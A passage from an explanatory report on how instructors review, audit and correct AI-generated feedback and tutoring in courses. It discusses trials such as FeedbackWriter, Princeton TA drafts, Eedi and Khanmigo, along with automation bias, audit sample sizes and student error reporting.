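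1. It found the sentences in which the student addressed the item.
2. It judged whether those sentences satisfied the item, and had to give a reason before its verdict.
3. It drafted a comment, which was praise if the item was satisfied and a guiding question if it was not.

The software showed the TA the results of each step. It highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, displayed the judgment as a checkbox, and placed the AI comment next to one that instructors had supplied from earlier semesters. If the TA reversed the judgment, the software replaced praise with a question, or a question with praise. A TA who disagreed with a comment could see whether the model had overlooked a passage or misread it.

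This only worked once the instructors had rewritten the rubric. One item had required "a thorough welfare analysis", and the TAs knew from the course what that involved. GPT-4o might have given credit for any mention of deadweight loss, the value a market loses when a policy distorts it. Under the new version, students had to explain why the loss exists and mention that it is quite large.

For the first assignment, the researchers randomly assigned some TAs to use FeedbackWriter and the others to use the same software without AI suggestions. They swapped the groups for the second assignment. Each student wrote a draft, received comments and revised it.

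| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Average score of first drafts | 47% | 50% |
| Average score of revised drafts | 69% | 67% |
| Average score on a later test | 59% | 56% |

After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts and other differences, the researchers estimate that AI suggestions raised scores on the revised drafts by 5 percentage points (0.50 standard deviations), or about two more rubric items per essay. The TAs spent about as long on each essay with the suggestions as without them.

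The size of this gain is uncertain because the researchers scored the essays with the same GPT-4o process that had produced the suggestions. If the process overlooked a point that an essay already covered, and the TA passed on its question, a student who added wording that the model recognized would earn a higher score. The researchers argue that bias is unlikely because students wrote the essays themselves, and a human expert agreed with the scorer on 84.6% of 2,100 judgments. Human scores for both groups would have been more convincing, though the expert needed over 13 hours to mark 60 essays.

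Scores on the later test, graded by people who did not know which kind of feedback each student had received, did not differ significantly. The analysis adjusts for the quality of the revised draft, which could hide a benefit that came from writing a better one. That benefit would be tiny by the paper's estimates, since a draft that was 5 points better went with a test score only about 0.45 points higher (0.09 × 5). Students had revised each point only once, so a lasting effect may need more practice.

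TAs used the suggestions selectively. They wrote 6,121 comments with FeedbackWriter, inserting an AI suggestion 3,141 times and one of the older instructor comments 1,348 times. They often edited suggestions when a student had nearly satisfied a rubric item. One student had called two goods "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's general question might have left the student thinking the answer was complete, so the TA added "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood the whole concept, TAs sometimes replaced several AI comments with one.

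The approved feedback was at least as accurate as what TAs wrote alone, and seems to have had fewer errors. GPT-4.1 judged 2.4% of its points inaccurate, compared with 4.0% in feedback written without AI suggestions. Model judges can miss errors, as the previous section showed, but GPT-4.1's judgments agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 comments.

### Drafts that appear after grading

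The Princeton trial tested whether TAs would be more likely to write optional feedback if they were given drafts. Mahinpei and colleagues worked with 11 TAs and 88 students on four homework assignments. One TA graded all the answers to a given question. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups and, from one question to the next, alternated which group's answers came with drafts. They could therefore compare how the same TA handled answers with and without drafts on the same question.

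The increase in feedback described earlier was 10.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.6 to 13.0. The time TAs took per character of feedback did not change significantly, but that measure covers only answers that received feedback, so it leaves out the time TAs spent reading drafts they decided not to use. Students rated the usefulness of the feedback almost identically, at 3.48 out of 5 for answers with drafts and 3.47 for those without.

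When TAs gave feedback on an answer that came with a draft, they used the draft 54% of the time. The share rose from 60% on the first assignment to a peak of 78% on the second, then fell to 34% on the last. TAs may have lost interest or been busier by the end of the semester.

Graduate TAs used the draft in 82% of the feedback they gave, compared with 41% for undergraduate TAs, and kept closer to its wording. Yet they rated the drafts lower, at an average of 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3. This may mean that they used drafts without reading them carefully. But they also gave feedback much less often, and may have done so mainly when the draft was good. The researchers did not check the drafts for errors, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

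The drafts also worked as a check on the TAs. In 3.9% of cases, a TA said after reading the draft that they would have given the answer a lower grade. Several TAs said drafts had pointed out mistakes they had overlooked, especially in long answers.

### How many errors reviewers catch

People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. The clearest way to measure it is to plant errors in the suggestions and count how many of the errors people correct. None of the three trials did this, and published tests of this kind with teachers or graders are hard to find.

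The FeedbackWriter logs allow a rough estimate of the share of GPT-4o's errors that TAs corrected. By the expert's standard, 15.4% of GPT-4o's judgments on rubric items were wrong, and TAs reversed 11.3% of all its judgments. If the expert was always right and every reversal was justified, TAs corrected about 73% (11.3 ÷ 15.4) of the wrong judgments. The share would be lower if some reversals were mistaken.

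It might also be lower because the paper's figures don't quite agree. Its averages per essay imply that TAs reversed about 8% of judgments, which would reduce the estimate to 53%. The expert and the TAs also looked at different sets of essays, and a single expert can be wrong. Still, TAs probably missed a sizeable minority of the wrong judgments, even though they knew the subject, had trained for the work and had the evidence highlighted for them.

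TAs reversed 0.7 judgments per first draft on the second assignment, down from 4.7 on the first assignment. The researchers attribute the drop to a clearer rubric. However, the groups had swapped, so different TAs were using the AI suggestions, and they may have checked them less carefully. Reporting the expert's agreement with the model separately for each assignment would help distinguish these explanations.

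The TAs thought some errors were easier to catch than others. GPT-4o tended to be too strict, and they found it easy to correct when it wrongly marked something as missing, because they could look for it in the essay. They had nothing to look for when it wrongly marked an item as satisfied, and one TA said that in such a case "I might skip over something". Approval therefore seems better at catching false alarms than missed errors.

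In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A TA checking a comment against a rubric has a different and usually easier task, but the result gives reason to doubt that expertise alone protects a reviewer, and TAs are closer to the inexperienced end.

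Better models could make the remaining errors harder for instructors to catch, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

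Reading feedback differs from searching an image, but similar pressures apply. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a TA reads 49 correct drafts for every faulty one, so almost every careful check finds no errors. Skimming saves time, and the TA seldom sees the consequences because nobody reports the errors that got through. The drafts also read well whether or not they are right, which is probably why TAs in the 2023 experiment described earlier ranked GPT-3.5's often faulty explanations so highly.

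A more accurate model can leave fewer errors in the feedback students receive, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when 10% of draft comments are wrong, but only 50% when 2% are wrong. Out of 10,000 comments, 200 errors would reach students in the first case and 100 in the second, so the more accurate model would still be the better choice.

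### Whether approval gives false assurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and found that people often can't do what the policies require. In experiments, people follow bad recommendations and also override good ones. A rule that requires human oversight can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to use. It can also shift the blame for mistakes from those who chose the system to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch them.

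Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an institution must first justify using the algorithm at all and then produce evidence that its staff can oversee it effectively. A university that followed this advice would test its reviewers before telling students that a person had approved their feedback.

The argument applies quite well to a TA with hundreds of drafts to approve. That TA probably didn't choose the model or write the prompt, and may have had no say in the deadline, but their name is on the comment. But Green was writing about government decisions, where a mistake can cost someone money or liberty, and a wrong comment on a practice exercise is usually less serious. Approval can also improve feedback without catching every error, as the pacing edits on Eedi and the extra comments in Michigan suggest. Green's objection is stronger against the claim that approval makes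 feedback reliable than against having the step at all.

Reviewers can make approval more effective by judging a student's work before they see the draft feedback. Mahinpei and colleagues adopted this order because instructors and TAs worried about over-reliance. A TA who has already found a mistake in an answer will notice if the draft praises it. All the Michigan TAs said they also formed their own view first, although the software did not require it.

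This order guards against wrong verdicts better than wrong explanations. A TA may agree with the draft that an answer is wrong but pass on a false reason for it. The order also takes time, because the TA has to read the student's work in full. The Princeton TAs had to do that anyway to grade it, so the order added little work. In a course where software does the grading, or where the exercise is ungraded, this reading would be most of the TA's work.

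A course could test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known bad comments in among the AI's drafts, as long as the software withdraws any that a TA approves. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to some scans, then tells the screener whether they caught them. The best comments to plant would be real errors from the course's own logs, since obvious fakes would make reviewers seem more careful than they are.

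Measuring one TA's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a TA catches 14 out of 20, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100 caught, the range narrows to about 60–78%. Small courses would have to combine the results of all their TAs. Planting errors may also improve reviewing, because errors become less rare and TAs promptly learn what they missed. The measured rate would then apply only while the planting continues.

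Combining the TAs' corrections would also help with shared faults. Suppose nine TAs review drafts that contain the same fault, and each has a 30% chance of recognising it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. In an ordinary approval system, a TA who noticed the fault would correct only their own batch, and those who missed it would send it on to students. If the software grouped corrections by rubric item and alerted all the TAs to any cluster, one TA's corrections could help protect the whole cohort.

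### How long approval takes

Consider a course with 1,000 students, ten assignments and one AI comment per student on each. At one minute per comment, approval takes:

1,000 × 10 × 1 minute = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

Approving the comments would take an instructor working alone 11 hours a week over a 15-week semester, or each of ten TAs just over an hour a week. Writing them by hand would take 2,500 hours in total, at the 15 minutes per student that Liu and colleagues recorded in the operating systems course.

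One minute may not be enough to read the feedback, though. With AI suggestions, the Michigan TAs sent an average of 286 words per essay. An adult who reads about 240 words a minute would need 72 seconds to read that, before looking at the essay. If checking a comment properly takes five minutes, the total rises to 833 hours. The TAs in Michigan and Princeton read the students' work themselves, and neither group saved time. A budget of one minute per comment allows only a quick read, so instructors shouldn't expect the results of a careful check.

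The benefit of this review time depends on the error rate. If 2% of the 10,000 comments are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, they stop 140 errors in 167 hours, or about 71 minutes per error. Reading only the comments flagged by the previous section's checker at its middle setting would take about 19 hours at the same pace. The checker flags 140 of the 200 errors, and reviewers with the same 70% catch rate would stop 98 of them. They might do slightly better because errors would be less rare, with one in eight flagged comments wrong.

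Live tutoring leaves even less time for each check. After the Eedi trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors played students and six others either supervised LearnLM or tutored alone. Supervised chats lasted longer (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but supervising tutors could handle 3.5 at once instead of 2.3, which works out to about 41 chats an hour instead of 35. With roughly eight turns in a chat, a supervising tutor had about 11 seconds of attention for each turn.

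By the same estimate, having a tutor supervise the AI reduced the cost of a chat only from £1.00 to £0.86. Less than half a penny of the £0.86 paid for the AI, and almost all the rest paid for the tutor's time, so a provider that wants to offer cheap tutoring has a strong reason to remove the approval step. Eedi plans to let the AI tutor run by itself and alert a person when a conversation goes off track, so a student will see each message before any tutor does.

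## Finding and correcting errors after release

When AI feedback goes to students without staff reading it first, staff can find errors afterwards by checking a sample or through student reports. A well-chosen sample gives a fair estimate of how often the feedback is wrong. Student reports are a poor guide to that rate because students miss most errors, but a single report can reveal a fault that has affected hundreds of students.

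### How many comments to check

The formula given earlier for test sets also applies to audits. Suppose a share p of all comments is wrong, and an auditor checks n of them at random. The probability that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of comments to check:

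n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of comments that are wrong | Comments to check | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 h |
| 1% | 299 | 25 h |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 h |

For low error rates, n is close to 3 ÷ p. Reading all 10,000 comments in the earlier example at this pace would take 833 hours, and an audit of 299 would take about 3% of that time. Small batches need slightly fewer checks. If nine comments in a batch of 900 are wrong, a sample of 254 is enough.

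A random audit of 299 drafts is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. In the Eedi trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a sample of that size from the 3,617 drafts would have had a 65% chance of missing all five factual errors that the tutors caught.

A sample with no errors sets an upper limit on the error rate. If an auditor checks 100 comments and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But a course that sent 10,000 comments could still have sent almost 300 wrong ones.

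The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If 1% of comments are wrong, an auditor who recognises only half of the errors would have to check 598 comments, rather than 299, for a 95% chance of finding an error. A second person could help by rechecking some of the comments that the first has passed.

### Choosing which comments to check

Errors often affect some students much more than others. Suppose 5% of students get wrong comments 20% of the time and everyone else gets only correct ones. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, and a random sample of 100 comments will contain no errors 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A sample with only one error may not reveal the pattern, and the chance of finding two or more is only 26%.

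If the auditor samples the affected group separately (a stratified sample), 14 of its comments are enough for a 95% chance of finding an error. To get the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group's result by its share of all comments. If the affected group accounts for 5% of comments, and the auditor finds ten errors in 50 of its comments and none in 50 from everyone else, the error rate is 10% in the sample but an estimated 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1% across the course.

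Staff usually won't know beforehand which group has the problem, so they have to choose likely ways to divide the messages. Dividing them by question is an obvious choice, since errors clustered on a few of the 38 questions in the Munich exam that Herklotz and colleagues studied. A random sample of 100 messages would have included only two or three per question on average. Sampling five from every question, or 190 in total, would have had about a 96% chance of including the quartile fault, which affected almost half the messages on its question. The chance of including the fault with euros and cents, which affected 10 of roughly 70 messages, would have been only about 54%.

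Error rates also vary by type of feedback. In the Python course that Heickal and Lan studied, false alarms were common in the AI's test cases, but few of its hints were incorrect, so a sample made up mostly of hints would have made the system look much safer than it was. Comments on wrong answers should also make up a larger share of the sample than comments on right ones, since in Munich they were about four times as likely to contain an error.

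Auditors can also sample by students' first language or disability status to look for the unequal treatment described earlier. They can use this information without including it in the model's prompt. Dividing the sample into too many groups makes each one too small to be useful, so a course might sample by task in every audit and by student group once a semester.

Samples from different versions of a system shouldn't be combined. If 30 comments sampled from each of ten assignments are all sound, the 300 together suggest an error rate below 1%, provided the system hasn't changed. If the course switched models before the last assignment, only the last 30 comments apply to the new model, and they rule out only error rates above about 9.5%.

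For an AI tutor, sampling whole conversations makes more sense than sampling single replies. *EduWild* (2026) provides categories an auditor could use, including missed errors, such as "Exactly right, well done" in reply to 7 × 8 = 54, and false alarms, such as rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. Others include explaining a method before asking what the student has tried, and explaining at the wrong level. An auditor who saw only one reply could easily miss these last two.

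### Whether students notice errors

The clearest evidence on what students notice comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois in 2021. The students explained short pieces of code in plain English. Software then marked each answer right or wrong and showed sample answers. The software predated large language models, but students had to decide whether to believe it, as they do with AI feedback.

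To produce more errors, the researchers set the software to mark two questions right and two wrong whatever the student wrote. A button next to the feedback was labelled "I think the autograder may have made a mistake". The table covers 36 students who took part online, and its report counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Student's answer | Software's mark | Cases | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
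| Wrong | Right | 52 | 2 (4%) |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 20 (23%) |
| Right | Right | 57 | 0 |

Students reported about half the false alarms but almost none of the missed errors. Most reports (20 of 32) were about correct marks. Seventeen of the 36 students said they had not reported every mistake they thought they saw.

Students learned less when the software marked a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The researchers later gave them slightly altered versions of the same questions and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of these errors. After a wrong answer, the chance of getting the new version right was 37% if the software had marked the first answer wrong, but 16% if it had marked it right. After a right answer, the chance was 67% if the software had marked it right, but 36% if it had marked it wrong.

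The researchers also interviewed a separate group of 29 students as they worked. For these students, missed errors did less harm and false alarms had no clear effect, perhaps because they had to explain their thinking. Students working alone spent a median of seven seconds on the feedback when the software wrongly marked them right, so few could have compared their answers closely with the samples.

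In a later experiment with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most learners struggled to detect its factual errors (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*). According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had an online textbook, search engines, a report button under every reply and a small cash bonus for reporting problems. The article also reports that their accuracy on practice problems was 25–30% when they encountered errors, compared with 60–66% in a group that encountered none.

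Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Errors reduced accuracy more for female participants and for those who knew less about statistics. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is an unreliable way for a beginner to find errors.

Students do much better when asked directly whether an answer is right. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 students two correct and two incorrect solutions from GPT-5.1. The students accepted only 7.9% of the incorrect solutions, but they also rejected 21.1% of the correct ones. They had studied the subject and knew their task was to judge the solutions. Those who used AI more often did somewhat worse.

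A course could occasionally ask students whether a comment is right, but many of their objections would be mistaken. If 200 of 10,000 comments were wrong and students judged them as accurately as those engineers, they would object to 184 of the wrong comments and about 2,060 of the 9,800 correct ones. Staff could keep the checking manageable by starting with questions where several students objected.

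Errors do not always prevent learning. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people who saw AI explanations with arithmetic mistakes or wrong final answers learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, though less than those who saw correct explanations. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), 252 learners received either no feedback or maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none, but they were more confused and took longer.

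Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. They report no such gain for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. Real feedback is usually right, so students have less reason to distrust it than people who see repeated errors. An occasional error in a course may therefore be more like the planted errors in the statistics chatbot.

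Warning students that AI can be wrong doesn't ensure that they will spot its errors. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment with 252 pupils at a Tokyo school, some of whom received such a warning. Warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but their error rate and the time they spent did not change significantly. The system's hints were all correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether the warning would help pupils spot mistakes.

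Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, asked 97 graduate students to write hints for faulty code, some with help from GPT-4. The students who had this help knew the AI hints could be incorrect or incomplete and that they had to check them. Inaccuracies in the AI hints still affected what they wrote, even when they had written their own hint first.

Changing how the chatbot writes may help a little. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. If every reply expresses uncertainty, students can't use it to tell which replies to check.

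### What student reports can and cannot show

A course may receive few complaints because it has few errors or because students rarely report them. Suppose eight students each report a real error in a semester. If students report 15% of errors, as in the chatbot experiment, there were about 53 errors. If they report 4%, as with the missed errors in the programming course, there were about 200. Researchers had asked students in both cases to look for mistakes, so the reporting rate in an ordinary course could well be lower.

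Reports also come mostly from students who feel the AI has treated them unfairly. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that students usually don't complain about points they get for wrong answers, so those errors would stay undetected. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports that automatic marking would have changed seven grades in a test on 61 exams. Three would have been too low and might have led to complaints, but the other four would have been too high.

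Students may excuse an error even when they notice it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a student whose AI tutor accepted an answer that said the opposite of what the code did. The student realised this after seeing the sample answers, but called the mistake "expected" because AI "doesn't remember a lot". Students usually played down mistakes by human tutors too.

Satisfaction surveys are a poor measure of errors. *WIP* (2025), which describes an AI homework tutor for circuit analysis, reports that 90.9% of 66 responses called the feedback helpful and one reported errors. Another student wrote that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct. The researchers put that response under "Other", so anyone who looked only at the error category would have missed it.

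Student reports are much more useful for detecting faults that affect many students, because staff need only one report to learn of the problem. If a fault affects 100 students and each has a 4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%. With ten affected students, it is 34%. These figures assume that students notice errors independently, but a convincing false explanation could mislead all of them.

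Staff should treat a single credible report of an error as a reason to check the comments other students received on the same task. A report button makes this easier if it records which comment the student is questioning. The button should appear beside praise as well as criticism, though few students will report praise. An optional question such as "What do you think the comment should say?" would help staff distinguish errors in the feedback from students' misunderstandings.

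Students also need an answer from a person, whether or not the law gives them a formal right to complain. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a system used in an 82-student online Python course at the University of Michigan. Students could rate the AI's hints and ask an instructor for help, and the instructor replied through the same system without learning who had asked. This anonymity may encourage students who are embarrassed to ask. An instructor's reply also helps a student who wrongly disputes a sound comment, because it can address the misunderstanding.

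Students may be more willing to question an AI's marks than a teacher's. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes students who readily challenged the AI's marks but were slower to challenge the teacher's own. In a few cases, the tool had deducted points because a screenshot had cut off part of the page or the writing was too faint, and the teacher restored them. The teacher and colleagues agreed that a person should regrade any contested work. But the errors in these cases had all lowered students' marks, and students are most likely to notice errors of that kind.

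### From one error to a correction

Errors are simplest to correct when everyone reads the same copy of the feedback. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculus course at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which a model answered students' questions on a public forum. The instructor reviewed the answers after they appeared and could endorse, edit, comment on or delete each one. An endorsement showed students that a person had checked the answer, and students in a survey said they still relied on this for trust. The deployment covered 569 questions, and the instructor edited 1.4% of the model's responses. Because the instructor could also delete a wrong answer or correct it in a comment, the 1.4% is not an error rate.

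A student who read a wrong answer before the instructor changed it might never return to see the correction. Private feedback is even harder to correct because each student has a separate comment and may already have used it. No course seems to have published an account of recalling a whole batch of AI comments, but the quartile fault in Munich, where GPT-4 used the wrong table, shows what a recall would involve.

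First, someone who knows the subject compares the reported comment with the student's answer, the task and the reference solution. If the comment is wrong, staff stop the system from sending more feedback on that question until they know the cause. They then read the system's other feedback on that question to see whether the error occurs elsewhere.

Next, staff look for every student affected. For the quartile fault, software could search all the messages on the question for values from the wrong table. For the fault with euros and cents, it could search for students who wrote 0.3021 and were told they were wrong. With only 70 students, reading every message would be almost as quick. In a course of 900, staff could check 59 of the messages that the search had not flagged. If none of them had the fault, probably fewer than 5% of the rest would have it. But 5% of 450 messages is about 22 students,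 so for a serious error it would be safer to contact everyone who received feedback on that question.

Staff then correct the prompt or the reference solution, generate new comments and check a sample before sending them. They should mark each old comment as withdrawn and leave it visible next to the new one. If it disappeared, a student who had copied its advice into their notes might not realise anything had changed.

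Students also need a direct message, because many will not reopen old feedback. It might read, "The feedback on your quartiles used the wrong table. Please ignore it and read the new comment." Staff should first contact students whose wrong answers the AI praised, since they have the least reason to look again. If students have already resubmitted work or received a grade because of the error, staff may also need to offer another attempt or correct the grade.

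With an AI tutor, staff also have to correct the saved conversation, or the model may repeat the mistake in later replies. They can remove the wrong statement from the text the model receives, or add a correction to that text, and show the student the same correction.

Finally, staff add the original submission to the set they rerun before each change to the system. For the quartile question, they would note that a good comment must use the new table. Adding a few similar cases, such as another question that introduces a table halfway through, would help them detect the same weakness elsewhere.

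### What the system must record

Finding and correcting errors after release requires the system to keep records from the start. A copy of a feedback comment alone may show that it was wrong, but not why it was wrong or who else is affected.

| What to record | What it allows staff to do |
|---|---|
| student, task and time of sending | find and contact the people affected |
| the exact version of the submission | judge whether the comment was right at the time |
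| the full prompt, including the rubric, reference solution and any course material | find the cause and other comments that share it |
| the model, its version and its settings | separate errors made before and after a change |
| the model's output and the text the student saw | tell a model error from a display or editing error |
| results of automatic checks and staff edits | find out why the error got through |
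| when the student opened the comment or resubmitted | see who may already have acted on it |
| student reports, staff decisions and corrections | link repeated reports and confirm that everyone got a correction |

Staff can store names separately from the feedback and link the two with a code, so that auditors see a student's identity only when they need to contact that student. Staff should keep the records at least until students can no longer resubmit work or question a grade.

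Some designs make these records harder to keep. In the campus tutor described at the start, the student's browser stores the recent dialogue. Unless the university's server also keeps a copy, staff cannot search those conversations for a fault, and a student who clears the browser may delete the only evidence. Staff who use an outside company's tutor should check before the semester starts that they can export the full records, because login records don't show which students received a wrong explanation.

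## Which parts of feedback instructors should keep

Instructors do more than catch errors when they comment on student work. They get students to try again, judge how hard to push them, draw on what they know about the class, notice what to teach next and take responsibility for the result. A model that never made a factual mistake could still do these things badly. Several recent trials help show how much these things matter, but most tested tutoring or lesson preparation, so their results apply to comments on submitted work only by analogy.

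### Getting students to use the help

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested tutoring with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in maths did Khan Academy exercises in their daily remedial sessions, with Khanmigo one click away. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software.

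The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, though the 95% interval just includes zero. The effect was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers a larger figure of 0.14, which is roughly the second-year effect divided by the share of students still in the remedial sessions (0.084 ÷ 0.61). That is a reasonable estimate for students who took part all year, but it is too high if students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit.

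The AI tutor itself may have added little, since earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice. Students' limited use of Khanmigo may explain this. In the message records of 563 students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote.

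The researchers suggest, in a passage quoted by Chalkbeat, that "human attention is the key ingredient" in personalised learning. Their trial didn't test that idea, but two randomised trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026) come close to doing so. Elementary school children used an AI literacy tutor either alone or with an adult whose job was to keep them engaged. The adults raised engagement by 71–80%, but this added only one to four minutes of use a week, and achievement did not improve. Simply encouraging children to use the software may not be the kind of attention that matters.

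### Knowing when to press and when to stop

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan conducted the University of Cambridge trial described earlier, in which teachers helped students with hard maths problems more than an AI tutor did. The trial tested tutoring and is separate from the Cambridge University Press & Assessment study. Ennion (2025), in *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, explains that the eight questions were deliberately above the level expected of the students, who could stop whenever they liked. The experiment was therefore designed to show how students respond to difficulty, including how long they persist and whether they would choose harder questions next time.

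In *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, Ennion and McLellan conclude that an AI tutor may keep students engaged "without reproducing the full scaffolding and co-regulatory capacities of a human tutor" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Scaffolding means adjusting help as a student progresses, and co-regulation means helping the student manage effort and frustration. Ennion mentions only one human teacher when describing the funding, so the result may partly reflect that person's skill.

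Pacing was also the most common reason the human tutors who supervised LearnLM on Eedi changed its drafts. The evidence conflicts on any single pacing rule that could go in the prompt, such as always giving a hint before the answer. In a November 2026 update of Stanford's review of AI in schools, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe Turkish high school students who did worse on an exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot than with one that gave hints. They also describe 199 American college students who scored higher when the AI gave the answer and an explanation right away than when it started with encouragement and hints.

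Making students work alone first doesn't reliably help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

Someone therefore has to decide how much help suits each task and group of students. The instructor is the obvious person to do this, though these experiments don't show that instructors usually choose well.

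### Knowing the class

A trial of lesson preparation suggests that students can lose something when teachers hand over work they used to do themselves. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes the experiment, which Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania led with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Researchers randomly gave some teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, these teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

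Students whose teachers used AI were modestly less motivated than students in the control group, finding lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important. Average scores on external exams did not change, but scores fell among students of teachers whose classes had been weaker before the trial. Walker and colleagues note that nobody had told the students their teachers were using AI, so they had no reason to react to the label.

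Sungu suspects that the teachers lost their "personal voice" and that the weaker ones used the material without changing it. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial doesn't compare teaching with AI to teaching without it.

Teachers' knowledge of their students can be very specific. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* describes a study in which seven maths teachers, with 521 students between them, used ChatGPT to fit word problems to students' interests. A problem about a particular video game interested students, but one about video games in general didn't. The teachers had to keep correcting ChatGPT's suggestions. A TA with 100 students won't know them that well, and personal knowledge can also bias teachers' feedback, as described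 earlier. But most instructors of large courses know what they have taught and which examples confused last year's class.

Instructors can also use that knowledge to choose the tasks. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who used Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Teachers chose which problems to assign and could upload their own. The half of the students who did at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who did fewer. This was not a randomised trial, so the more active students may simply have been more motivated.

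### Learning from students' questions

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the Goblins study, also led a trial of an AI assistant for college students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose half the instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant used GPT-4o and the course's own materials.

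Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though that estimate was only marginally significant. Participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

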